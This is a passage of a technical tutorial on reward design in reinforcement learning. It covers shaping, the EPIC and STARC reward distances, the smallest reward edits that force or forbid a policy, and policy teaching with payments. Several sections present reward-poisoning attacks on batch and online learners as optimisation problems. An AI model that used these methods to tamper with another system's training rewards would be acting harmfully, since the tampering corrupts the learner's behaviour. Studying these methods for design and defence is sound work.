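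Bonuses that don't come from a potential can change the optimal behavior at much smaller sizes. Suppose the owner gives the robot a bonus of 2.2 for stepping onto the path, and the robot can step back to the gate without a penalty. Stepping on and off forever earns 2.2/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 11.6, while taking the path and delivering earns 11.2, so an optimal robot never delivers the parcel. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses of this kind. They also proved a converse, that any added term that isn't potential-based will change the optimal policies for some reward and some set of transition probabilities. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) restates this result.

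### Distances that discount shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that is zero when two rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling. The calculation first replaces each reward with a standard version:

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers both $R(s,a,s')$ and the average that the formula subtracts for $s$ by the same amount, so the shaping cancels. The second step removes scale by computing the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

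EPIC compares rewards even on transitions that can't happen in training. Gleave and colleagues explain why with three states that a user ranks A, B, C from best to worst. If the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A, so watching it in training would not expose the error. Once A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state.

They also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the return an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, it is at least 160 times the L2 size of the true reward times the distance, so a distance of 0.01 permits a loss of 1.6 times that size. Shaping can also inflate the L2 size without limit. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no bound on regret as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst achievable returns.

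Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), does give such a bound, and a matching lower bound on the worst case. It uses the environment's transition probabilities. In the version they favor, the standardized reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

which equals $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, the amount by which an action beats the fixed policy π in that state. Dividing by a norm removes scale, and another norm then measures the distance. The result is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order.

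If π is the policy that crosses the lawn, the standardized rewards at the gate are 0, −1 and −1.9, the negatives of the gaps. With the L2 norm for both steps, the robot's possible edits compare as follows.

| Change to the robot's reward | L1 size | STARC distance | Best action at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | 30 | 0 | Lawn |
| Put a potential of 100 on the path's far end | 190 | 0 | Lawn |
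| Cut the lawn's reward from 10 to 9 | 1 | 0.48 | Lawn and path tie |
| Cut the road's delivery reward from 10 to 0 | 10 | 0.38 | Lawn |

STARC gives sensible values in the first three rows, but the last row shows that it still doesn't measure whether the agent's behavior changes. Cutting the road's reward changes how some policies rank. Always taking the path used to be worse than a random mix of 60% lawn and 40% road and is now better, but no optimal agent would do either.

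The choice of norm also matters after standardization. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs and measured how well each distance correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for STARC with L2, and 0.873 for STARC with L1. Replacing L2 with versions of L-infinity in EPIC reduced its correlation to 0.052. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9 instead of 0 because of sampling noise, although the distances still ranked the test rewards correctly.

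EPIC and STARC distances both become harder to compute as environments grow. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) describe a 10-by-10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one cell at a time can experience fewer than 400 of them. The missing rewards distort EPIC's averages, so they propose a variant with extra averaging terms. They also object that STARC's value functions can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances were supposed to make unnecessary.

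Researchers still use EPIC mainly to check learned rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning vision-language models to score robot behavior brought them closer in EPIC distance to the true reward in every environment tested. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it and revises the code. Each further round of revision helped less, probably because the revisions mainly tuned coefficients, and the paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence. A learned reward can also be close to the reference reward, the one that comes with the environment, without producing good behavior. On two humanoid tasks, nine learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural.

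### What would each measure stand for in practice?

L1 suits a designer who pays for each unit of change, as with tolls or subsidies. Shaping costs money in that setting, because someone has to pay the bonus of 90 before collecting the charge of 100. Hamming distance suits a reward made of written rules, where the work is rewriting and reviewing each changed rule, though a designer would also want to cap the size of each change.

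It is less obvious what practical burden the L2 norm measures. If each situation is weighted by how often it occurs, the norm measures the typical size of the reward change the agent encounters, with large changes counting more than proportionally. This may be a reasonable proxy for disruption.

L-infinity limits the distortion of any one judgment. This matters when a reward model, trained on human comparisons, scores a language model's answers. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) analyzes a training method that penalizes departures from the starting model with strength β. If the reward model never misjudges the difference between two answers' scores by more than ε, the resulting error in the log of the ratio of their probabilities is at most ε/β. A limit on the average error could not provide this guarantee, because a small average can include one badly misjudged pair among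 thousands of good ones.

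## How is the smallest reward change found for a whole policy?

The delivery robot chose a route once, at the garden gate, but most agents choose an action at every step. Changing the reward for one action also changes the Q-values of earlier actions that can lead to it. The number of policies also grows quickly with the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, so comparing a target policy with every other policy soon becomes impractical.

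If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known, the designer can avoid these comparisons by solving a convex program, a minimization problem in which every local minimum is also global. The solution is the smallest edit that makes a chosen policy optimal. The program needs only one inequality for each action that the policy does not take.

### Why does fixing the policy help?

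When an agent behaves optimally, its Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{b} Q^*(S',b)\big].$$

Here $S'$ is the next state, drawn at random according to the transition probabilities, and $b$ ranges over the actions available there. The maximum causes the difficulty. As the rewards change, the best action in a state can switch, and the formula for the Q-values switches with it. But a designer who has chosen a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ already knows which action should be best in each state, and can put that action's Q-value in place of the maximum:

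$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(S', \pi^\dagger(S'))\big].$$

These equations are linear. Solving them gives each Q-value as a weighted sum of the rewards, where a reward's weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent collects it.

The replacement is valid only if the target action really is the best one in every state. The designer therefore requires

$$Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s).$$

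These inequalities are also linear, and any reward that satisfies them makes the target the only optimal policy. Ng and Russell had used similar inequalities to describe all the rewards that could explain an observed policy. Minimizing the distance from the original reward, subject to such inequalities, finds the smallest change.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wrote out the resulting optimization program in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. In their setting, an attacker alters the rewards in a dataset, and a learner then estimates the environment from the data and computes the optimal policy for that estimate. Researchers published much of this mathematics as work on reward tampering, but it applies equally to reward design, because an attacker and a designer with the same target policy need the same edit.

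Each entry in the dataset records a state, an action, a reward $r_t$ and the next state. Let $T_{s,a}$ be the set of entries in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{r,\,R,\,Q} \quad & \|r - r^0\| \\
\text{subject to} \quad & R(s,a) = \text{average of } r_t \text{ over } t \in T_{s,a}, \\
& Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s')), \\
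& Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The original rewards are $r^0$, and $\hat P$ contains the learner's estimated transition probabilities. The attacker changes only rewards, so $\hat P$ stays fixed.

The first constraint sets the learner's reward estimate for each action in each state to the average of the rewards it has seen for that pair. If every state-action pair appears once, the program edits the reward function directly. If a pair appears 50 times, raising its average by 1 takes a total change of 50, so frequently recorded actions require larger changes under L1. The number of appearances doesn't matter under L-infinity, because the attacker can raise all 50 entries by 1 and the largest change is still 1.

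Ma and colleagues prove that the program has a solution for every target policy. They use the Bellman equation to compute rewards from chosen Q-values. Suppose the target action has a Q-value of ε in every state and all other actions have a Q-value of 0. The corresponding rewards are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest. This reward works for any transition probabilities, but it ignores the original reward, so it is usually much farther from the original than necessary.

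### An example with two states

Ma and colleagues' simplest test has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent stays. The target policy is to move in both states, with a margin of 1, and the L2 norm measures the size of the reward change.

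Write $m_A$ and $m_B$ for the rewards for moving out of each state, $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the rewards for staying, and $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ for the values of the two states under the target policy. The target wins by the margin if

$$m_A + 0.9\,V(B) \ge s_A + 0.9\,V(A) + 1,$$
$$m_B + 0.9\,V(A) \ge s_B + 0.9\,V(B) + 1.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the values:

$$m_A + m_B - s_A - s_B \ge 2.$$

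The left-hand side starts at −2, so the edit has to raise it by 4. Each of the four rewards has a coefficient of size 1, so the coefficient vector has Euclidean length 2. By the formula for one rival, the L2 edit must be at least 4/2 = 2. Raising both rewards for moving by 1 and lowering both rewards for staying by 1 achieves this minimum, so the smallest edit swaps the rewards.

| Action | Original reward | Original Q-value | New reward | New Q-value |
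|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The swap is also the smallest edit under L-infinity, with a size of 1. Under L1 the minimum is 4, which the designer can reach by lowering only the two rewards for staying, by 2 each. An edit can be much smaller if it only has to stop "stay" from being the best choice everywhere.

A reward-shaping edit that Ma and colleagues try for comparison also has an L2 size of 2, but the agent continues to stay.

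### Estimating the size of the edit in advance

The original Q-values give a rough idea of how large the edit will be. In each state, take the highest Q-value among the other actions, subtract the target action's Q-value and add ε. Let Δ be the largest result over all states, or zero if every result is negative. In the two-state example, Δ = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2. With one data point per state-action pair, Ma and colleagues' bounds under L-infinity are

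$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\Delta \;\le\; \text{smallest edit} \;\le\; \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\Delta.$$

The lower bound comes from the state where the target action's Q-value is farthest behind the best rival's, by a gap of Δ. To close that gap, either the target action's Q-value has to rise by at least Δ/2 or the rival's has to fall by at least Δ/2. If no reward changes by more than δ, no Q-value can change by more than δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ/(1 − γ). So δ must be at least (1 − γ)Δ/2.

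To get the upper bound, we can raise the Q-value of every target action by Δ/2, lower all the others by Δ/2, and calculate the rewards that produce these Q-values. This changes no reward by more than Δ/2 + γΔ/2. In the two-state example, this procedure gives the swap.

The bounds for that example are 0.1 and 1.9, and the actual minimum is 1. At γ = 0.9 the upper bound is 19 times the lower one, and at γ = 0.99 it is 199 times. The lower bound can't be improved without further information about the environment. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, between two rooms, and then stays in the chosen room forever. The first room gives a reward of 1 at every step, including the step of entering, and the second gives 0.9. The Q-values at the entrance are again 10 and 9, so a margin of 1 again gives Δ = 2. Lowering every reward for the first room by 0.1 and raising every reward for the second by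 0.1 changes the Q-values to 9 and 10. This edit has an L-infinity size of 0.1, which equals the lower bound.

The two examples have the same Q-values, discount factor and margin, but the two-state example needs an edit ten times as large as the rooms example. In the rooms, the agent collects a changed reward at every step after its choice, so the effect builds up. In the two-state example, the agent follows the target policy after either staying or moving once, so its later rewards are the same and only the immediate rewards can make the values of the two actions differ.

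### Tests in grid worlds

Ma and colleagues also tested their program on two mazes, using the L2 norm and a margin of 0.1. In the first, the agent receives −1 for entering a white cell, −10 for entering a gray cell, and 2 for reaching the goal. The target was a quicker route through two gray cells, which the agent would not choose under the original rewards. The smallest edit that made the agent take this route had size 2.64, while the vector of all original rewards had norm 21.61. In the second maze, the agent receives −1 for each step, 1 for reaching a nearby exit, and 2 for reaching a distant one, so it leaves by the nearby exit. The smallest edit that sent it to the distant exit had size 0.38, while the original reward vector had norm 11.09.

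These edits are about 12% and 3% of the rewards' norms, but the Q-gap is a more reliable measure of how easy the agents were to redirect. Adding 100 to every reward would make the norm far larger, and so shrink the percentage, without changing the agent's behavior, the size of the smallest edit, or the Q-gap.

The smallest edit can be odd. In the first maze, the L1 edit changes only the reward for choosing "go up" after the agent has already reached the goal, raising it by 3.27. The agent stays at the goal forever in this maze, so it can collect that bonus at every step after it arrives. Because delay makes the bonus worth less, the agent hurries to the goal through the gray cells. The edit is correct for the environment as Ma and colleagues define it, but it would have no effect if the maze ended when the agent arrived, because the agent would never take the rewarded action.

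In the second maze the L1 edit has a total size of 1.05 and changes 12 of the 124 rewards.

### Checking only the neighbors

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, define the margin in terms of whole policies. A policy's score is its long-run average reward per step,

$$\rho^\pi = \sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\, r(s, \pi(s)),$$

where $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the fraction of time the agent spends in state $s$. The target's score must exceed the score of every other policy by at least ε. Written out directly, this takes $|A|^{|S|} - 1$ inequalities for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions.

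Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the target's neighbors, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are $|S||A| - |S|$ of them. With 10 states and 4 actions, the number of comparisons falls from 1,048,575 to 30.

To see why this works, let $\pi'$ be the neighbor that takes action $a$ instead of the target action in state $s$. Its score trails the target's by

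$$\rho^{\pi^\dagger} - \rho^{\pi'} = \mu^{\pi'}(s)\,\big[Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where the Q-values assume that the agent follows the target policy afterwards. If the agent spends some time in every state, a lower score for every neighbor means that the target action has the highest Q-value everywhere, so the target is optimal. Now start from any other policy. As long as a policy isn't optimal, switching its action in some single state raises its score. Repeating such switches eventually leads to the target, and the last policy before it is a neighbor. The starting policy can't score higher than this neighbor, which is at least ε behind.

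The argument depends on every policy visiting every state. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left for a reward of 1 or right to a pair of buttons. The red button gives a reward of 0 and the green one gives 20. The target policy is to go left, and to press red if the agent ever reaches the buttons. Changing only the first choice makes the agent go right and press red, for a reward of 0. Changing only the second still makes it go left, for a reward of 1. Neither neighbor beats the target, but going right and pressing green does, with a reward of 20. Ma and colleagues' inequalities would detect the problem, because they compare the Q-values of the two buttons even though the target policy never reaches them.

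Comparing Q-values in every state can also be too strict. A designer who wants the agent to go left may not care which button it would have pressed had it not gone left. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) require the agent to match the target policy only in states that the target policy visits. Rakhsha and colleagues' method doesn't apply to this version, but Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for an approximate solution.

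The two kinds of margin also differ in rarely visited states. If a neighbor spends 1% of its time in the state where it differs from the target, a score margin of ε requires a Q-value margin of 100ε in that state. A designer who sets the margin on scores may therefore have to make large edits in states the agent rarely enters.

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends the neighbor result to discounted rewards. It also covers attacks that change the transition probabilities. This generally makes the problem non-convex, because the fractions $\mu^\pi(s)$ become unknowns and the constraints multiply them by other unknowns. In the earlier paper's tests on a chain of 100 states, finding a reward edit took 0.83 seconds, whereas an approximate method for editing the transitions took 157 seconds.

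### Leaving the target's own rewards alone

The calculation becomes simpler still if the designer changes only the rewards for actions outside the target policy. The value of following the target then stays fixed, so the designer can treat each rival action separately. For a neighbor $\pi'$ that takes action $a$ in state $s$, Rakhsha and colleagues' solution is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\rho^{\pi'} - \rho^{\pi^\dagger} + \varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi'}(s)}\right\}.$$

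Each rival's reward falls just far enough for the target to win by the margin, and the answer is the same under every norm.

This restriction can make the edit larger. In the two-state example, with the margin on Q-values, the designer would have to lower both rewards for staying by 2. The L1 size is still 4, but the L2 size rises from 2 to 2.83 and the L-infinity size from 1 to 2. Rakhsha and colleagues also found in their simulations that the unrestricted edit could be much smaller.

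The restricted edit has an advantage when the attacker is penalized each time the agent receives an altered reward. If the edit lowers only the rewards for rival actions, the attacker is penalized only when the agent tries one, whereas changing the rewards for target actions brings penalties for as long as the agent behaves as the attacker wants. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that when a learner tries rival actions ever more rarely, the attacker's average penalty per step falls toward zero.

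### Paying for a policy from a budget

Someone who controls the whole reward can easily penalize unused actions. An employer or a teacher often can't, and has to offer payments instead. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) calls this problem policy teaching. Its examples include a teacher who gives out gold stars and a firm that offers discounts. The principal, who wants to influence the agent, adds payments to the agent's own rewards, and the agent plans to maximize the total. Payments can't be negative, and their expected discounted sum must stay within a budget.

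In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes give a linear program for making a given policy strictly best at the lowest expected payment. Its constraints are Ng and Russell's inequalities with a margin. The expected payment is calculated for an agent that follows the given policy from its starting state, so a payment promised in a state that the agent never visits adds nothing to this expectation. The problem is much harder when the principal must also choose which policy to pay for.

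Zhang and Parkes attach payments to states, and such payments can't make "move" strictly best in both states of Ma and colleagues' example. The agent collects the payment for being in A whether it then stays or moves, so moving is better only if B is worth more than A. Moving out of B likewise requires A to be worth more than B, and both conditions can't hold at once. Zhang and Parkes note that paying for state-action pairs removes this limitation.

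With payments for actions, the example shows how expensive it can be to do without penalties. Suppose the agent starts in A. Moving must beat staying once and then moving, so

$$V(A) \ge 1 + 0.9\,V(A) + 1,$$

which means that $V(A)$ must be at least 20. Under the original rewards, moving forever is worth nothing, so the principal has to supply the whole 20. A payment of 2 for every move does exactly this, since 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. With a smaller budget, no scheme of payments can achieve the margin. Lowering both rewards for staying by 2 has the same L1 size as raising both rewards for moving by 2, but an agent that always moves never incurs the penalty.

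In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes treat policy teaching as one of a wider class of problems in which someone changes an agent's surroundings to influence its decisions. They identify the version with a known agent as an inverse optimization problem, and Ahuja and Orlin's problem as a special case.

In practice, the principal may not know the agent's rewards, and behavior alone can't reveal their scale. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car buyer, to whom a five-dollar discount wouldn't matter. In their method, the principal guesses a reward consistent with the agent's behavior and offers the payments that would work if the guess were right. If the agent does something else, its response rules out the guess and adds new inequalities, and the principal repeats the process with a better guess.

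*Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, and extends the method to targets that specify only part of a policy. All of this assumes that the agent plans well and responds to the current payments without trying to influence future ones. An agent that expected better offers could profit by holding out, although Zhang and Parkes say that a simple rule can still teach the policy if the agent is patient enough.

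The same inequalities can also be used for estimation alone. In *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010) introduce an inverse Markov decision process for medical choices. They assume that patients maximize their expected years of life, weighted by quality, and look for the weights on health states that would make a patient's observed decisions optimal. In their example, the weights have to be inferred from when a patient chooses to have a liver transplant from a living donor.

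## What does it take to forbid a behavior instead of requiring one?

A designer has to specify a whole policy before computing the smallest reward change that makes the agent follow it. Often the designer knows only what the agent should not do, like the delivery robot's owner, who wants it off the lawn and doesn't care which other route it takes. The designer then also has to find which of the acceptable policies requires the smallest reward change.

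### Leaving a cone

Requiring a solution means moving the objective into that solution's optimality cone. The cone is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two objectives in it, so a solver can improve an edit step by step without getting stuck at one that is only locally best.

Forbidding a solution means moving the objective into the cone of some other solution. The acceptable objectives form the union of all the other cones, which usually isn't convex. In the three-route network, A takes 7 minutes, B takes 9 and C takes 10. Suppose a planner wants drivers off A and accepts a tie. Cutting either B or C to 7 minutes works. But halfway between these two edits, B takes 8 minutes and C takes 8.5, so A is still the fastest route.

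In *Subset-Constrained Inverse Matroid Optimization*, Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Soto (2025) describe the same geometry for problems where any of several solutions is acceptable, with a cone for each acceptable solution. They also consider problems where the goal is to prevent an outcome, such as a buyer wanting to stop a single supplier from winning every contract.

With only a few alternatives, the planner can find the smallest edit for each one and keep the cheapest. Routes A and B have three links between them, and A and C have six, so the formula for one rival gives these sizes:

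| Norm | Tie B with A | Tie C with A | Cheaper replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| L2 | 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 | 3/√6 ≈ 1.22 | B |
| L-infinity | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 0.5 | C |

C was the slowest route on the original map, but under L-infinity, moving traffic to C requires a smaller change than moving it to B. C has four links and B has only one, so small changes to each link add up to more on C. A planner who chooses L-infinity to keep every change small therefore also determines where the traffic goes, perhaps without realizing it.

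The required margin can also change which route replaces A. Under L2, B needs the smaller edit if a tie is enough. If the new route has to beat A by half a minute, B needs an edit of 2.5/√3 ≈ 1.44 and C needs 3.5/√6 ≈ 1.43, so C replaces A instead. If C runs past a school, the planner should forbid C as well.

### Forbidding a route is not the same as blocking a traveler

Network interdiction also discourages the use of certain routes, but its goal is to make the traveler's best remaining route as long as possible. The interdictor, such as a police force trying to slow down smugglers, has a limited budget for lengthening or removing links. A planner who forbids a route instead looks for the smallest edit that keeps the traveler off it.

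Suppose the interdictor and the planner can each change travel times by a total of 2 minutes. The interdictor adds 2 minutes to A, raising the fastest trip from 7 minutes to 9. The planner can instead take 2 minutes off B, which ties it with A and leaves the fastest trip at 7. With a limit of 1 minute, the interdictor can still succeed by raising the fastest trip to 8, but the planner would count that result as a failure because every driver stays on A.

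### Admissible policy teaching

An MDP usually has too many policies for the designer to try every replacement. Banihashem and colleagues study how to forbid behavior in this setting. For each state, the designer lists the permitted actions, and a policy is admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits.

They assume that the agent adopts some deterministic policy whose score is within ε of the best. The score is the expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ. The designer doesn't know which of these near-optimal policies the agent will adopt, and so has to prepare for the worst of them. Let $r^0$ be the original reward, $r$ the new one, $\rho^\pi(r^0)$ the score of policy π under the original reward, and $N_\varepsilon(r)$ the set of policies that the agent might adopt under the new one. The problem is

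$$\min_r \; \max_{\pi \in N_\varepsilon(r)} \; \|r - r^0\|_2 - \lambda\, \rho^\pi(r^0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{every policy in } N_\varepsilon(r) \text{ is admissible.}$$

The constraint keeps every inadmissible policy at least ε behind the best one, so a tie no longer counts as success. The λ term favors good performance, measured by the original reward because that still describes the task the designer wants done. If λ = 0, only the size of the edit matters, while a larger λ makes the designer accept a larger edit in return for better performance. The inner maximum selects the near-optimal policy that does the task worst.

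### Why is even a rough answer hard to find?

Banihashem and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even when λ = 0. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield efficient algorithms for a huge class of problems, many of which have resisted decades of effort. An approximate answer is no easier. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether the smallest edit has size at most ξ or is larger than

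$$\xi \cdot \sqrt{(|S|\,|A|)^{1-p}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Since $p$ can be tiny, the factor is almost √(|S||A|). With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that square root is 100. A promise to come within a factor of nearly 100 would be very weak, and no efficient algorithm can make a promise of this kind for all MDPs unless P = NP.

The proof turns a covering puzzle into a reward design problem. The puzzle is to decide, given 3k elements and a list of three-element subsets, whether some k of the subsets together contain every element. For example, with six elements (k = 2) and the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the answer is yes, because the first and third subsets contain all six elements.

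In the corresponding MDP, the agent first moves at random to one of several states, most of which represent elements. In the state for element 4, the agent can take a forbidden action or move to the state for either subset that contains 4. The subset states initially have zero reward. Banihashem and colleagues choose the other rewards so that the forbidden action is worse than moving to a subset state by the required margin if one of those subset states has a reward of 1. Raising one subset's reward to 1 therefore prevents the forbidden action in the states for all three of its elements. Doing this for the first and third subsets solves the problem with an edit of L2 size √2.

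One extra state prevents the designer from raising every subset's reward. In that state, the forbidden action leads to a random subset state, so it becomes too attractive when the subset rewards add up to much more than k. Suppose the third subset were {1, 5, 6}. Element 2 would then need the first subset, element 4 the second and element 6 the third, for a total of 3 instead of 2. The designer would have to make up the difference by changing rewards in the element states or the extra state. The MDP contains many copies of those states, and the designer would have to repeat the change in each one. With enough copies, the edit exceeds √k by the factor in the theorem, so an algorithm that came within that factor of the smallest edit would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

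The hard part is choosing the replacement, since an efficient method can approximate the smallest edit that forces a given policy. Banihashem and colleagues therefore study a substitute problem, in which the designer picks a single admissible policy together with the edit that forces it. The resulting objective value exceeds the original optimum by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}} \sqrt{|S|\,|A|},$$

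where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest discounted fraction of time that any deterministic policy spends in a state it visits. The substitute problem is just as hard to approximate, but it lets an algorithm search over policies instead of rewards.

### When actions don't affect what happens next

The problem becomes easy if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. An example is a website that picks an article for each visitor, provided that its choice doesn't affect who visits later.

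In each state, the replacement that needs the smallest reward edit is the permitted action with the highest original reward. If an edit makes the agent choose a worse permitted action, swapping the new rewards of the two actions makes it choose the better one instead, and the swap never increases the L2 size of the edit.

Let $b$ be the replacement and $m$ the lead it needs over the other actions, which is ε divided by the fraction of time spent in the state. The smallest edit lowers every other reward that exceeds some level $x$ down to $x$, and raises $b$'s reward to $x + m$. The level solves

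$$\sum_{a \ne b} \max\{0,\; r^0(a) - x\} \;=\; x + m - r^0(b),$$

which means that the total reduction equals the increase.

For example, suppose a state has a forbidden action with reward 5 and two permitted actions with rewards 3 and 1, and the margin is 0.4. The equation becomes 5 − x = x + 0.4 − 3, so x = 3.8. The forbidden action's reward falls from 5 to 3.8, the better permitted action's rises from 3 to 4.2, and the other's stays at 1. The edit's L2 size is 1.70. Making the action with reward 1 the best by the same margin would take an edit of size 3.12.

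With a second forbidden action worth 5, both forbidden rewards would fall to 4.2 and the replacement's would rise to 4.6. The replacement's reward would then change more than either forbidden reward, because raising it helps the replacement outrank both forbidden actions.

### Bounds and a local search

For general MDPs, Banihashem and colleagues bound the total cost of their substitute problem, counting both the edit and the lost performance. Let Φ be the size of the edit plus λ times the score that the agent loses compared with the unrestricted optimum. Let $\Delta_\rho$ be the score lost by the best admissible policy. Then

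$$\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big)\Delta_\rho \;\le\; \Phi \;\le\; \Big(\lambda + \frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Big)\Delta_\rho + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}.$$

The lower bound holds because every admissible policy loses at least $\Delta_\rho$ and also needs some edit to become optimal. The upper bound comes from forcing the best admissible policy. The two can be far apart. With γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and $\mu_{\min}$ = 0.01, the coefficient of $\Delta_\rho$ is 1.05 in the lower bound and 101 in the upper bound. With ε = 0.1 and 100 state-action pairs, the last term of the upper bound adds another 100. The bounds are too loose to help choose an edit, but they show that rarely visited states can make a large edit necessary.

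A second pair of bounds replaces $\Delta_\rho$ with $\Delta_Q$, which is defined using Q-values. Each admissible policy has a largest Q-value gap among the actions it chooses in the states it visits, and $\Delta_Q$ is the smallest of these largest gaps across all admissible policies. The coefficients in these bounds are $\lambda\mu_{\min} + (1-\gamma)/2$ and $\lambda + \sqrt{|S|}$.

An algorithm called Q-greedy finds this policy efficiently. In each state, it picks the permitted action with the smallest gap, then identifies the state where that gap is largest. It removes every action that could lead to that state, along with any states left without a permitted action, and repeats. It stops when a possible starting state has been excluded, and returns the best policy it has found.

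The third method is a local search. It starts with the best admissible policy and calculates how much the reward must change to force it. Then it goes through the states that the policy visits, starting with the largest gaps. In each state, it bans the current action, finds the best remaining policy, and calculates the reward change needed to force that policy instead. If the objective improves, the search keeps the new policy and the ban, and starts another round. Each round shrinks the set of permitted policies, so the search always ends, and its result is never worse than forcing the best admissible policy. The method needs a table of all states, which limits it to small environments.

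Banihashem and colleagues compared the three methods in simulated environments with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping onto the edge of a cliff. The second has goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbids the action that leads to the 50-point goal because someone might have tampered with that goal. In the third, the agent earns 10 on each patch of grass, but the designer wants it to stay off the grass. The numbers below are the size of the edit minus the score under the original reward, so lower is better.

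| Environment | Best admissible policy | Q-greedy policy | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Tampered action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

At the cliff, the search kept its starting policy, a longer but safe path to the goal. In the other two environments, it switched to a worse policy that took a smaller reward change to force. With the tampered action, the new policy led the agent to the goal worth 5 instead of the one worth 10. On the grass, it led the agent to a different destination with a lower total reward.

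At the cliff, the Q-greedy policy moves the agent back and forth between the starting cell and the cell below it, so the agent never reaches the goal. The policy is admissible because the agent stays away from the edge. Its gaps are small because each gap measures the loss from one action followed by optimal behavior. One step in the wrong direction delays the agent only slightly if it then heads for the goal, but this policy turns it around every time. Each move has a reward of −1, so the policy's score is −1, and the remaining 2.93 of its objective value is the edit needed to make the agent behave this way. A designer who asks only that the agent avoid the edge, and who looks for a replacement one gap at a time, can end up editing the reward to produce useless behavior.

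### Why not use a very large penalty?

In a finite MDP with an agent that optimizes exactly, subtracting a large enough number from the reward of every forbidden action prevents those actions whenever an admissible policy exists. An inadmissible policy spends at least a fraction $\mu_{\min}$ of its time in a state where it takes a forbidden action, so a penalty $p$ lowers its score by at least $\mu_{\min}\,p$. A penalty of $(\Delta_\rho + \varepsilon)/\mu_{\min}$ on every forbidden action therefore puts all inadmissible policies at least $\varepsilon$ behind the best admissible one. The designer doesn't have to choose a replacement, because the agent finds the best admissible policy by itself. This is consistent with the hardness theorem, which concerns the smallest edit, because the penalty may be far larger.

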